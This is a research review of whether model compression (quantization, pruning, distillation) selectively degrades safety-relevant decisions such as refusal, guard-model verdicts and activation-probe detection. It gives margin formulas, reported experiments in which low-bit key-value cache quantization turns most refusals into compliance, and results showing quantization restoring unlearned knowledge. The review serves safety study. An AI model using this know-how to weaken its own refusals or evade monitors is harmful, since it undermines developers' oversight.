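# Does model compression selectively erase safety-relevant distinctions?

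## What compression does to a model, and what selective loss would mean

Model compression means reducing the memory or computation a trained neural network takes to run. Large language models need it because of their size. At 16 bits per weight, the usual precision of a released model, 70 billion weights take up about 140 GB, more than an 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*). Converting Llama 3.1 8B from 16 bits to a common 4-bit format shrinks it from 14.96 GiB to 4.58 GiB and makes it generate text about two and a half times as fast, according to the documentation of *quantize*, the conversion tool of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally.

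The safety problem is that developers test the original model, usually at 16 bits, while users talk to a build, meaning one particular compressed copy. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes how a third party has often made the build with a single command. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) observes that people apply the original's evaluation to the build and that few recheck the build itself. Ordinary quality scores are a poor substitute for rechecking, since *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found builds that kept their scores but lost much of their refusal behaviour.

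### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can encode sixteen values, so every weight in a 4-bit build has to move to one of sixteen levels. The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, works on a group of weights at a time. It derives a step size, or scale, from the largest weight in the group. For *b* bits, *LQ-LoRA* (2023) gives the scale as

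s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

Quantization divides each weight w by a step size s and stores the nearest whole number. When the model runs, it multiplies that number by s again. For example, if a group contains the weights 0.70, 0.12, −0.31 and 0.04, the largest is 0.70 and the highest 4-bit code is 7, so the step size is 0.70/7 = 0.1.

| Original weight | 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
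| Stored code | 7 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Weight in the build | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Error | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 |

If all four inputs equal 1, these weights add up to a score of 0.55 in the original and 0.50 in the build. This difference changes a decision that requires a score above 0.52, but not one that requires a score above 0.30.

If a fifth weight of 2.1 joins the group, the step grows to 0.3, so 0.70 becomes 0.6, and both 0.12 and 0.04 become zero. Because one outlier makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, practical formats give each small group of weights its own scale. This takes extra space, and Kaya's default 4-bit builds, with groups of 64, use 4.5 bits per weight including scales and offsets. Under the standard approximation in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter, so the typical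 error at 8 bits is about one sixteenth of that at 4.

Four names come up again and again in work on compressed language models. They differ in how they choose the rounded values.

- GGUF is llama.cpp's file format. Its k-quants divide the weights into super-blocks of 256 and then into smaller groups, each with its own scale and often its own minimum, and round within the group. Q4_K_M, the medium 4-bit variant, comes to 4.89 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B.
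- AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, runs sample text through the model to find the channels with large activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output). It scales up the weights on those channels before rounding and scales the inputs down to match, so these weights lose less precision.
- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds the weights of a layer column by column. After each step it adjusts the weights still to come, to cancel the error in the layer's output on sample text.
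- NF4, from Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, divides each block of 64 weights by its largest and rounds to sixteen fixed levels. Quantiles of a normal distribution set the levels, which therefore crowd together near zero, where most weights lie.

The sample text matters because errors of equal size can do very different amounts of damage. When Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39 when they chose the channels using activations on sample text, but choosing 1% at random left it at 24.23. A small part of a network can therefore matter a great deal, and methods like AWQ use text supplied by the developer to find that part. Ferrara notes that developers choose this text to preserve capability and that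 it carries no signal about bias. The same concern applies to refusal, because the procedure may not protect the weights that handle harmful requests if the sample contains few of them. This is a reason to suspect harm, but there is no evidence of it yet.

Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. Wanda, a common method, removes weights that are small and receive weak activations. Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, channels or layers. This more readily speeds up a model on ordinary hardware, whereas the scattered zeros from unstructured pruning often need special hardware or software to save time.

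Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Some developers first cut the original model down by pruning, then train what remains to imitate the full model. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes this as current practice where training a student from scratch costs too much. A distilled model has new weights throughout, so what it loses depends on the training text as well as on its size. If that text contains no examples of the teacher refusing, the student may not learn when to refuse.

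### Where a safety distinction can live

Safety depends on a model, or a monitor watching it, distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones. In a deployed system, the chat model itself can make this distinction by answering some requests and refusing others. Earlier work that Kaya reviews found that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, and that a single direction in the model's activations, the refusal direction, mediates it. A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal.

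A guard model, such as Llama Guard 3, is a separate model that classifies a chat model's requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Compressing a reward model, which scores replies in training or helps choose among candidates, raises much the same problems as compressing a guard model. An activation probe is far smaller. It computes a score from the chat model's internal activations, often just a weighted sum, to detect a condition such as a harmful request. A linear probe on a model with 4,096 activations per token has about 4,096 weights.

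Discussions of "monitoring under compression" often conflate two situations. In the first, the developer compresses the chat model but leaves the monitor unchanged. If the monitor is a guard model, its verdicts on incoming requests stay the same, because the requests never pass through the chat model. Its verdicts on replies can change, because the compressed model writes different replies. A probe is affected more directly, because it was trained on the original model's activations but is now applied to the compressed model's. If it starts to miss harmful requests, the compressed model may have lost the relevant information, or may represent it in a form the old probe can't detect. Training a new probe on the compressed model's activations can distinguish between these explanations.

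In the other situation, the developer compresses the monitor itself. This mostly applies to guard models and reward models, which can have billions of weights and take up memory that the chat model also needs. Compressing a probe of 4,096 weights would save almost no memory. If a developer compresses both the chat model and its guard and the pair then catches less, the result alone does not show which compression caused the drop.

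### Counting changed decisions

The plainest measure of compression damage is net shift, the change in a rate between original and build. The rate may be accuracy, or the share of harmful requests refused. Churn is the share of individual decisions that differ, in either direction. A build can have plenty of churn and no net shift, as in this invented case of 100 yes-or-no decisions:

| | Build right | Build wrong | Total |
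|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If compression makes five of a model's 100 decisions worse and five better, accuracy stays at 80%, but churn, the share of decisions that change, is 10%. The change in accuracy equals the number of improvements minus the number of deteriorations, divided by the total number of decisions. *HiFA4* (2026) uses this identity to argue for counting improvements and deteriorations separately.

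Refusal rates can change even when accuracy does not. Suppose 50 of the 100 requests are harmful and 50 are harmless, and the original model handles 40 of each correctly. Suppose also that the five deteriorations are harmful requests that the compressed model now answers, and the five improvements are harmless requests that it no longer refuses. Refusal of harmful requests then falls from 80% to 70% and over-refusal falls from 20% to 10%, while accuracy stays at 80%.

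Real builds show the same cancellation. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted an image classifier, ResNet 50, to 8 bits and compared its decisions with the original's on 7,854 images. One build corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Accuracy fell by 0.15 points, but 4.07% of decisions changed, or about 320 images. About a hundred of these went from one wrong label to another. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, leave such cases out by counting only changes between right and wrong as "flips", so their figures understate churn. Rane also found that two builds made with the same recipe but different draws of 256 calibration images disagreed on 3.44% of inputs.

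Improvements nearly match deteriorations even though the original model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the decision margin, the distance between a model's score and the point where its decision would change. On multiple-choice questions, they measure it as the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, that gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers, some of them to correct ones, and 5.0% of the right answers.

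Guard models and probes produce scores, which become decisions only when someone sets a threshold. AUC measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless cases without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. *Silent Alarm* (2026), for instance, uses changes in AUC to compare danger recognition across quantization levels. But a working monitor has to keep false alarms rare, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a more useful measure for it. This is the share of harmful cases the monitor catches when the threshold lets only, say, 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm.

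Recall at a low false-positive rate can fall sharply while AUC barely changes. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmful cases score above every harmless case, while the other ten score above only half of them. AUC is 0.95, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 90%. Compression then slightly lowers the scores of 30 of those 90 cases, so they score above 97% of harmless cases instead of all of them. AUC falls only to 0.941, but recall drops to 60%. This monitor would pass an evaluation that reports only AUC. Recall also depends on whether the threshold is reset after compression. If compression lowers every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same and the old threshold misses cases, but resetting the threshold on the compressed build recovers them all.

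### When a loss is selective

Selective loss is a loss on safety-relevant decisions larger than the loss on comparable other decisions in the same build. Written as a difference,

selective loss = (loss on safety decisions) − (loss on comparable decisions),

with the same measure on both sides, be it accuracy, AUC or recall. A positive result beyond sampling error counts as evidence that safety suffers more.

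A fall in refusal gives only one of the two numbers in that subtraction. The build may have become worse at everything, including refusal. Or it may refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often, as in the 50-and-50 example above. In that second case, users get more harmful answers, which should concern a developer, but the build separates the two kinds of request about as well as the original did.

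Whether a safety loss looks selective therefore depends on what it is compared with, because compression affects some abilities more than others even when safety is not involved. Von Rad and colleagues measured how much of its original performance Llama 3.1 8B kept after compression. With half its weights pruned by Wanda, it kept 84% of its score on knowledge questions and 40% on reasoning. With 4-bit AWQ, the figures were nearly 100% and 87%. If the pruned model's safety score had fallen by a third, that loss would look large compared with the loss in knowledge but small compared with the loss in reasoning. General text-quality scores are even less suitable for comparison, because they average over whole replies, whereas a refusal can depend on a few tokens. A fair comparison for a guard model that flags requests about weapons would be a classifier of the same size and design that flags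 requests about a harmless subject, tested on examples that were equally hard before compression.

### Rare inputs, close decisions and small late changes

Three hypotheses would explain why safety might lose more than its share, and they predict different things.

One possibility is that compression makes a model worse at handling rare inputs. A network has seen few examples of an unusual hazard or a strange phrasing, and compression methods that minimise average error on sample text give such cases little weight. If this is right, performance should fall as much on rare harmless subjects as on rare dangerous ones, and the model should still handle common harmful requests fairly well.

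Another possibility is that compression harms close decisions, whatever they are about. Rounding shifts scores a little, and the decisions nearest the threshold change. Evidence from outside safety already supports this. A pre-registered test in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that changed decisions concentrate where the original model's confidence is low. Rane found the same on ResNet 50, where the original's margin predicted which inputs would flip with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.97. The pattern weakened on two smaller networks whose 8-bit builds lost accuracy, because a badly damaged build changes confident decisions as well. Quantization may also shrink margins roughly in proportion rather than add plain noise, a proposal by Wu and colleagues that *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports. On either account, safety would lose more overall only if more of its decisions were close,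 and the extra loss should disappear once an experimenter compares decisions with equal margins.

The last hypothesis concerns behaviour added by small, late changes to the weights. Developers usually teach a model to refuse late in training, and if that moves the weights only slightly, rounding might undo it. In the rounding example, suppose that safety training had raised the second weight from 0.09 to 0.12. Both values round to 0.1, so the change disappears from the build. Rounding can also exaggerate a change. A weight that training moved from 0.04 to 0.06 goes from 0.0 to 0.1 in the build, a change five times too large. With a step of 0.1 and weights spread evenly between the levels, a shift of 0.03 carries about three weights in ten across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The average change is therefore preserved, but with a lot of noise. Experiments are needed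 to show whether the behaviour survives too. The hypothesis predicts that a build will drift back towards the model's behaviour before safety training, and that other late additions, such as a required answer format, will fade along with refusal.

A jailbreak prompt, written to stop a model from refusing, can be rare, close to the threshold and dependent on late training at the same time. A drop in refusal on such prompts is consistent with all three hypotheses, so experiments have to vary one of these properties while holding the others constant.

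## Theory: which decisions compression should change

Writing the three hypotheses as formulas shows where their predictions differ. It also shows that two of them, rarity and closeness, partly overlap.

### Rare groups

The most developed theory of why compression should hurt rare inputs comes from fairness research. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, asked why pruning a face classifier costs some demographic groups more accuracy than others. They start from a group's excess loss, the rise in its average loss (the error that training minimises) when pruned weights θ̄ replace the original weights θ*:

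R(a) = J(θ̄; D_a) − J(θ*; D_a),

where D_a is the data of group a and J the average loss on it. Their main theorem puts a ceiling on this quantity:

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · ‖θ̄ − θ*‖ + ½ λ(H_a) · ‖θ̄ − θ*‖² + O(‖θ̄ − θ*‖³).

The distance ‖θ̄ − θ*‖ is how far pruning moved the weights, and it is the same for every group. The gradient norm ‖g_a‖ measures how steeply the group's loss changes at the point where training stopped. The largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), λ(H_a), measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. In an invented example, pruning moves the weights by 0.1. The loss of a common group with gradient norm 0.1 and curvature 2 can then rise by at most about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while the loss of a rare group with gradient norm 0.9 and curvature 10 can rise by at most about 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14.

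A group's rarity affects its gradient after training. At a minimum of the total loss, the groups' total gradients cancel. If there are two groups and one has nine times as many examples, the smaller group's average gradient must be nine times as large for the sum to be zero. The smaller group's average loss therefore changes more steeply around the trained weights.

The curvature term depends on how close a group's decisions are. For a yes-or-no classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, Tran and colleagues bound λ(H_a) by an average over the group's examples that contains the factor f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability. That factor is largest for the closest decisions, at 0.25 when f is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when f is 0.01 or 0.99. So a rare group may lose more simply because more of its decisions are close, and rarity can have a separate effect only through the gradient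 term.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by ethnicity, then pruned it by setting the smallest weights to zero. The White group, 42% of the data, kept its accuracy and gained a little at heavy pruning. The group labelled Others, 7% of the data, started with lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm, and its accuracy fell sharply. They then retrained pruned networks to equalise loss across groups, which should narrow the accuracy gap if the theory is right. With 90% of a small network's weights removed, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 13.4 to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% pruning, the gap grew slightly.

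The theorem assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and that the weights change little enough to ignore the third-order term. The second assumption is doubtful when pruning removes 90% of the weights. The argument about group sizes also assumes that training has converged, and it no longer applies if the network fits every training example so well that all the gradients vanish. A more basic limitation is that the theorem gives only an upper bound on the harm to each group, so the actual harm may be smaller. The bound assumes that pruning changes the weights in the worst direction for each group, but a change in the opposite direction would improve performance on that group, as happened with the White faces.

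The derivation doesn't assume that weights are set to zero, so it also covers rounding. For safety, the groups are kinds of hazard. The theory predicts that a compressed chat model should keep refusing requests that safety training covered heavily but start answering unusual ones, such as a question about an obscure toxin or a request in a language with little safety data. A compressed guard model should lose recall on its rarest categories first. An activation probe should miss the same cases, and retraining the probe should not recover them, because the compressed model no longer computes the information needed to detect them.

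### Close decisions

The close-decisions hypothesis has a simpler formula. Let m be the margin, the signed distance between the original's score and the threshold, and let compression add an error ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A decision with positive margin changes when m + ε falls below zero, that is, when ε < −m. The probability of this is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The normal curve is symmetric, so the same holds for negative margins, and

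P(change) = Φ(−|m|/σ).

| Margin, with σ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision changes | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

This alone can make safety look fragile, even if compression does not specifically damage it. Suppose half the harmful requests in a test have margins of 0.5 and half have margins of 3, while every item in the harmless comparison has a margin of 3. The same noise then changes 15.5% of the safety decisions and 0.1% of the decisions on harmless items.

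Unbiased noise can also produce a net shift. Suppose the original model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and all 100 decisions have margins of 0.5. Noise turns about 28 refusals into answers and three answers into refusals, so the refusal rate drops from 90% to 65%. If the model originally answers 90 of 100 harmless requests, the same noise raises over-refusal from 10% to 35%. Both error rates move towards 50%, whereas a general weakening of refusal would lower over-refusal. Testing harmful and harmless requests together can therefore distinguish noise from a general weakening.

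Several kinds of model follow the formula closely. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested it on two language models that fill in many tokens at once, with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Among token choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% changed in the first model and 51% in the second, close to the 50% expected by chance. Across all margins, a normal curve with one fitted σ differed from the observed rate by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) confirmed the same curve on reward models.

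Finer rounding should change only decisions that were closer to a tie, and *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found this pattern. The most confident decision that an 8-bit GGUF build of one small model changed had a probability of 0.66 in the original, compared with 0.97 for NVFP4, a 4-bit format. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. It then manipulated uncertainty through further training and showed that uncertainty caused the changes.

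For refusal, this implies that compressed models will still refuse blatantly harmful requests but respond differently to borderline ones. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that as precision fell, refusal of overtly harmful requests held up while bias in open-ended answers grew. It attributes the stable refusals to the wide margins that alignment training had given them. Compression should also make old failures more frequent and seldom create new ones, since a close decision flips to the next most likely option. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this in AI agents that call software tools, where only 0.18% of the quantized agents' failures were new. A developer could therefore look for vulnerable refusals by sampling the original model's response to each harmful request several times and noting which requests it sometimes answers.

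Speaker verification is a useful parallel for guards and probes because it accepts or rejects a voice by comparing a similarity score with a cutoff. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports that 2-bit rounding spoiled 24% of decisions within 0.01 of the cutoff and 0.016% of those more than 0.1 away. A monitor with a strict false-alarm limit has a further problem, because noise spreads out the harmless scores too. Suppose harmless scores have mean 0 and harmful ones mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. With the cutoff set to allow 1% false alarms, recall is 95%. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.5 raises false alarms to 1.9%, and moving the cutoff to restore the 1% rate lowers recall to 89%.

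Rare inputs often have small margins, which makes the two hypotheses hard to separate. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of a small decision model's answers on the question types it was trained on and 21.4% on public benchmark questions. But 59% of the benchmark questions had margins below 1, compared with 4% of the trained types, so the difference is roughly what small margins alone would produce.

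A single σ for all inputs is an approximation. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that the two methods in a pair tended to err on the same texts (average correlation 0.82). The size of the original model's internal activations helped predict which texts. Two requests with equal margins can therefore carry different risks of a changed decision, and an experiment that matches only on margin could mistake the effect of noisier inputs for a safety effect.

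### Refusal as a linear classifier

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, apply the formula to refusal. They treat refusal as a linear classifier on the model's activations h(x), with margin m(x) = wᵀh(x) − θ, so the model refuses when the activations lie far enough along the direction w. If compression adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to each activation, the margin changes by wᵀε, whose standard deviation is σ‖w‖. The chance of losing a refusal is then

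P(refusal lost) = Φ(−m(x) / (σ‖w‖)).

The same expression applies to a linear activation probe, with w as the probe's weights. Averaging it over all requests the original model refuses gives the expected share of refusals lost. If those requests have similar margins, the share stays near zero at first as noise grows, then rises quickly.

Their experiment compressed the key-value cache. While generating text, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at each layer and reads them back for every new token. In long conversations this cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators often store it with fewer bits. The weights stayed at 16 bits throughout. The experiment covered eleven models from 3.8 to 72 billion weights and 1,894 prompts. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, these shares of the original's refusals turned into compliance:

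| Model | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |

The sudden collapses are too large for the formula to explain, although they resemble the climb it describes. With unbiased noise, no refusal can have more than a 50% chance of changing, so the formula cannot produce a loss of 90%. Gemma's jump between 3 bits and 2 is also too steep. The rounding step becomes 2.3 times as large, and if the noise grows in proportion, a loss of 0.8% can become at most about 15%. Either the noise has a systematic direction or a refusal consists of several decisions, any of which can break it. For example, if each refusal depended on five independent decisions and each had a 40% chance of changing, 92% of refusals would break.

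These results also don't establish selective loss. Qwen's collapse was general. At 6 bits, its perplexity was 1,803 times the original's, and its pass rate on a test of following harmless instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral at 4 bits lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, but perplexity measures text quality, so it is a poor comparison. On a test that mixes harmful requests with harmless lookalikes, Yi 1.5 9B at 2 bits answered 55% of the harmful requests it had refused before compression, while its over-refusal rose from 2% to 85%. It had lost the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, rather than becoming more permissive.

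Xu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the gap between perplexity and refusal. Perplexity depends on all of a model's activation directions, and refusal depends on a few. If those few carry a hundredth to a thousandth of the average signal, the same noise hurts refusal 100 to 1,000 times as much as perplexity. They assume that ratio because it would fit the observed gap. Their finding that outliers matter is better supported. When all channels in a layer share one step size, the largest channel sets it, as the weight of 2.1 did in the rounding example, and a refusal signal in small channels disappears. Giving each channel its own step size prevented all the lost refusals at Gemma's most sensitive layer and about half of them at Qwen's.

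The remedy therefore differs by model. Gemma's 2-bit loss fell from 91.8% to 2.7% when each group of 64 channels had its own quantization step. The same change hardly helped Qwen at 4 bits, but keeping the first two layers of the cache at 16 bits cut its loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. The number of bits evidently does not determine how much noise reaches refusal.

### Do margins shrink?

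A rival account does not assume that compression errors average to zero. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly (m′ ≈ c·m + b, with c usually below 1), and that the fitted line predicts how often decisions change in 16 language models, according to *Sirius-Tiamat*.

Shrinkage alone changes no decision, since half of a positive margin is still positive, but it makes decisions easier for noise to change. If m = 2 and σ = 1, the chance of a change is 2.3%, and halving the margin raises it to 16%, as doubling the noise would. An offset b can change decisions even without noise, because it shifts every margin in the same direction and flips those on one side of the threshold that are closer to it than the size of b. For refusal, the important question is whether such an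 offset exists and favours compliance.

The evidence for shrinkage is mixed. When *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the line to its own decision model, the slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 while the offset fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. At each precision, margins moved down by a constant amount, and the noise grew as precision fell. *HiFA4* found narrower margins after quantizing attention to 4 bits, even on questions the model still answered correctly. *Precision-Induced Miscalibration* reports that models instead become too sure of their answers at low precision.

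Part of a downward shift in margins may come from how researchers measure them on questions with many options. After compression, the margin is the gap between the original model's choice and whichever other option now scores highest. Noise can raise any of those other options, and the comparison always uses the highest, so the margin shrinks on average even if the noise is unbiased. A guard or probe with a single score should not show this effect because it has no other options to compare.

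The largest dataset on the question suggests that compression acts like unbiased noise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals, token by token on the same text. Where the original's top two tokens were close, compression lowered the margin between them in 50.4% of cases in the median copy. Compression methods also disturbed margins about as much as random weight noise did when both changed the model's predictions by the same amount. However, the text was mathematics, general knowledge and Wikipedia, so this does not rule out a bias specific to refusal.

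The study's main result is that the share of decisions changed by compression, measured as changed top tokens, is about equal to the average total variation between the original's and the compressed copy's token probabilities. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. If the original gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the copy gives them 50% each, total variation is 0.10. Across all 802 copies, the median ratio of changed top tokens to average total variation was 1.05, so an average of 0.05 meant that about 5% of top tokens had changed. Developers more often report KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. It is harder to interpret because the share of changed decisions grows roughly with its square root, so a copy with a hundredth of the KL divergence still has about a tenth of the changed decisions.

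Felicio also gives a version of the flip formula for a whole set of decisions. For small, symmetric disturbances,

share changed ≈ ½ × (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the disturbance).

If 10% of decisions lie within each unit of margin near zero and compression moves margins by 0.4 on average, about 2% of decisions change. A developer could estimate that density in the original model, for refusals and for comparable harmless decisions, and predict before compressing it whether a larger share of the refusals should change.

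### Small late changes

The last hypothesis is that a behaviour that depends on many small, coordinated weight changes should survive rounding, while one that depends on only a few may not. As in the earlier rounding example, a step of 0.1 erases an update from 0.12 to 0.14 and turns one from 0.14 to 0.16 into a jump from 0.1 to 0.2. Over many weights, these errors tend to cancel. Suppose training raises 100 weights by 0.02 each, a total of 2.0, and the weights are spread evenly between the rounding levels. About 20 of them cross a boundary and move by 0.1, so the total change after rounding is also 2.0, give or take 0.4. With 10,000 weights, the total is 200, give or take 4.

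The cancellation fails when the weights are not spread evenly. If an outlier sets the rounding step at 0.1 and the rest of the group lies between −0.03 and 0.03, all of those weights round to zero, with or without a small update. Pruning is worse in this respect because it deletes the updates to small weights without enlarging others to compensate.

The strongest evidence that compression can undo late training comes from unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress particular knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that 4-bit quantization restored a substantial part of the suppressed knowledge. A small 2026 replication found the same with Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about invented authors that the model could not have met in its original training. A model that had never learned the answers gave them an average probability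 of 0.10, and one that had learned them gave 0.99. Three unlearning methods lowered this to between 0.03 and 0.09. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits the probability rose to 0.67 and 0.65 for two of the methods and to 0.21 for the third, which had changed the weights two to four times as much as the others had. Removing the smallest 30% of weights raised it above 0.93 for all three without hurting the models' general performance.

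Both the size and the location of the updates thus appear to matter. For one of the methods, 76% of the largest changes in one type of layer were in the smallest tenth of the weights, which pruning deletes first. But unlearning may also suppress an answer by so narrow a margin that any equally large change to the weights would restore it. Adding random noise to the weights would test this explanation, and researchers have since run such matched controls on refusal.

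Refusal training may or may not change the weights as little as unlearning does. Like unlearning, it leaves the underlying ability in place and teaches the model not to use it. Refusal also depends on one direction in the activations and on the first few tokens of a reply, which suggests a small change. But a single direction in the activations can result from coordinated changes to millions of weights, which rounding would preserve. Developers also usually teach refusal together with the rest of a chat model's behaviour, whereas unlearning methods try to alter as little else as possible. 4-bit rounding doesn't erase late training in general, since chat models can still hold a conversation after it.

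Fine-tuning can survive 4-bit rounding even when it uses little data. The decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat* improved from 73.6% to 87.3% accuracy after training on 2,818 examples, and its 4-bit build still scored 85.8%. The key-value cache results also count against the hypothesis, because those models lost refusals with every weight intact. Erased weight updates therefore cannot be the only cause. The missing measurement is how much safety training changes each weight, relative to the rounding step at that weight.

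If the hypothesis is right, a compressed chat model should refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often, as the model did before safety training. A guard model fine-tuned from a general language model should behave more like that original model, and might stop using its required answer format as well as misjudging requests. Compression should damage a probe's ability to detect harmful requests less than it damages refusal, provided the model learned to represent harmful subjects from its original training text. A compressed model that answers a bomb-making request while a probe on its activations still flags the request would fit the hypothesis well.

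### What would refute each hypothesis

The rare-inputs hypothesis fails if rarity makes no difference among decisions with equal margins. It would also be weakened if compression impaired the handling of common, well-covered harmful requests as much as obscure ones. If compression impaired decisions about rare hazards but not about equally rare harmless subjects, rarity would not be the reason.

The clearest evidence against the close-decisions hypothesis would be that refusals change more often than harmless decisions with the same margin and noise. Experimenters would have to estimate the noise separately for each kind of input, given what Chang and colleagues found. It would also count against the hypothesis if mild quantization removed refusals with wide margins, or if most changes were from refusal to compliance when equal numbers of refusals and answers lay at the same distance from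 the threshold.

A build would contradict the late-changes hypothesis if its new errors did not resemble those of the model before safety training, or if it lost refusals but kept harmless habits that developers added at the same stage with equally small updates. If random noise of the same size removed just as many refusals, the loss could be explained without assuming that compression rounds away the updates.

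## Experiments on rare classes, rare facts and rare features

Experiments on image classifiers provided the first direct evidence that compression degrades some decisions much more than others. Researchers have since run similar tests on disease classifiers and on language models' factual knowledge and internal features. In the image studies, compression impairs recognition of rare diseases most, but one large study of language models found that it reduces knowledge of popular facts proportionally more than knowledge of obscure ones.

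### Thirty networks at a time

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared populations of 30 networks. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights will classify some of those images differently, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network cannot show what pruning did. The paper's main case was ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers pruned some networks by gradually removing the smallest weights during training, so the networks could adapt, and quantized others after training without further adjustment.

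Their class-level test allows for the overall drop in accuracy. For each network, they subtract overall accuracy from accuracy on one class. If overall accuracy falls from 77% to 73%, a class that falls from 80% to 76% has kept its relative position, while one that falls from 80% to 66% has lost ten points more than average. They then compare the 30 differences from compressed networks with the 30 from uncompressed ones using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. If p is 0.05 or less, they count the class as disproportionately affected.

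A second measure works on single images. An image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar if the label predicted most often by the 30 compressed networks differs from the one predicted most often by the 30 uncompressed networks. This comparison doesn't use the true label, so exemplars, like churn, include improvements as well as new errors.

| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes that shifted | Exemplars |
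|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed (32-bit) | 76.68% | | |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by four points, 637 of the 1,000 classes shifted, and 10.27% of the test images were identified as exemplars. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain, so a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

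The figures for mild compression are much weaker evidence. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 50 significant results, and the paper describes no correction for multiple tests. The 58 classes at 16 bits are close to that number, and the 68 at 30% sparsity are only slightly more. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, chance would produce about one false positive in every two comparisons. Hooker and colleagues found one shifted class at 30% sparsity, one at 50%, none at 70% and two at 90%.

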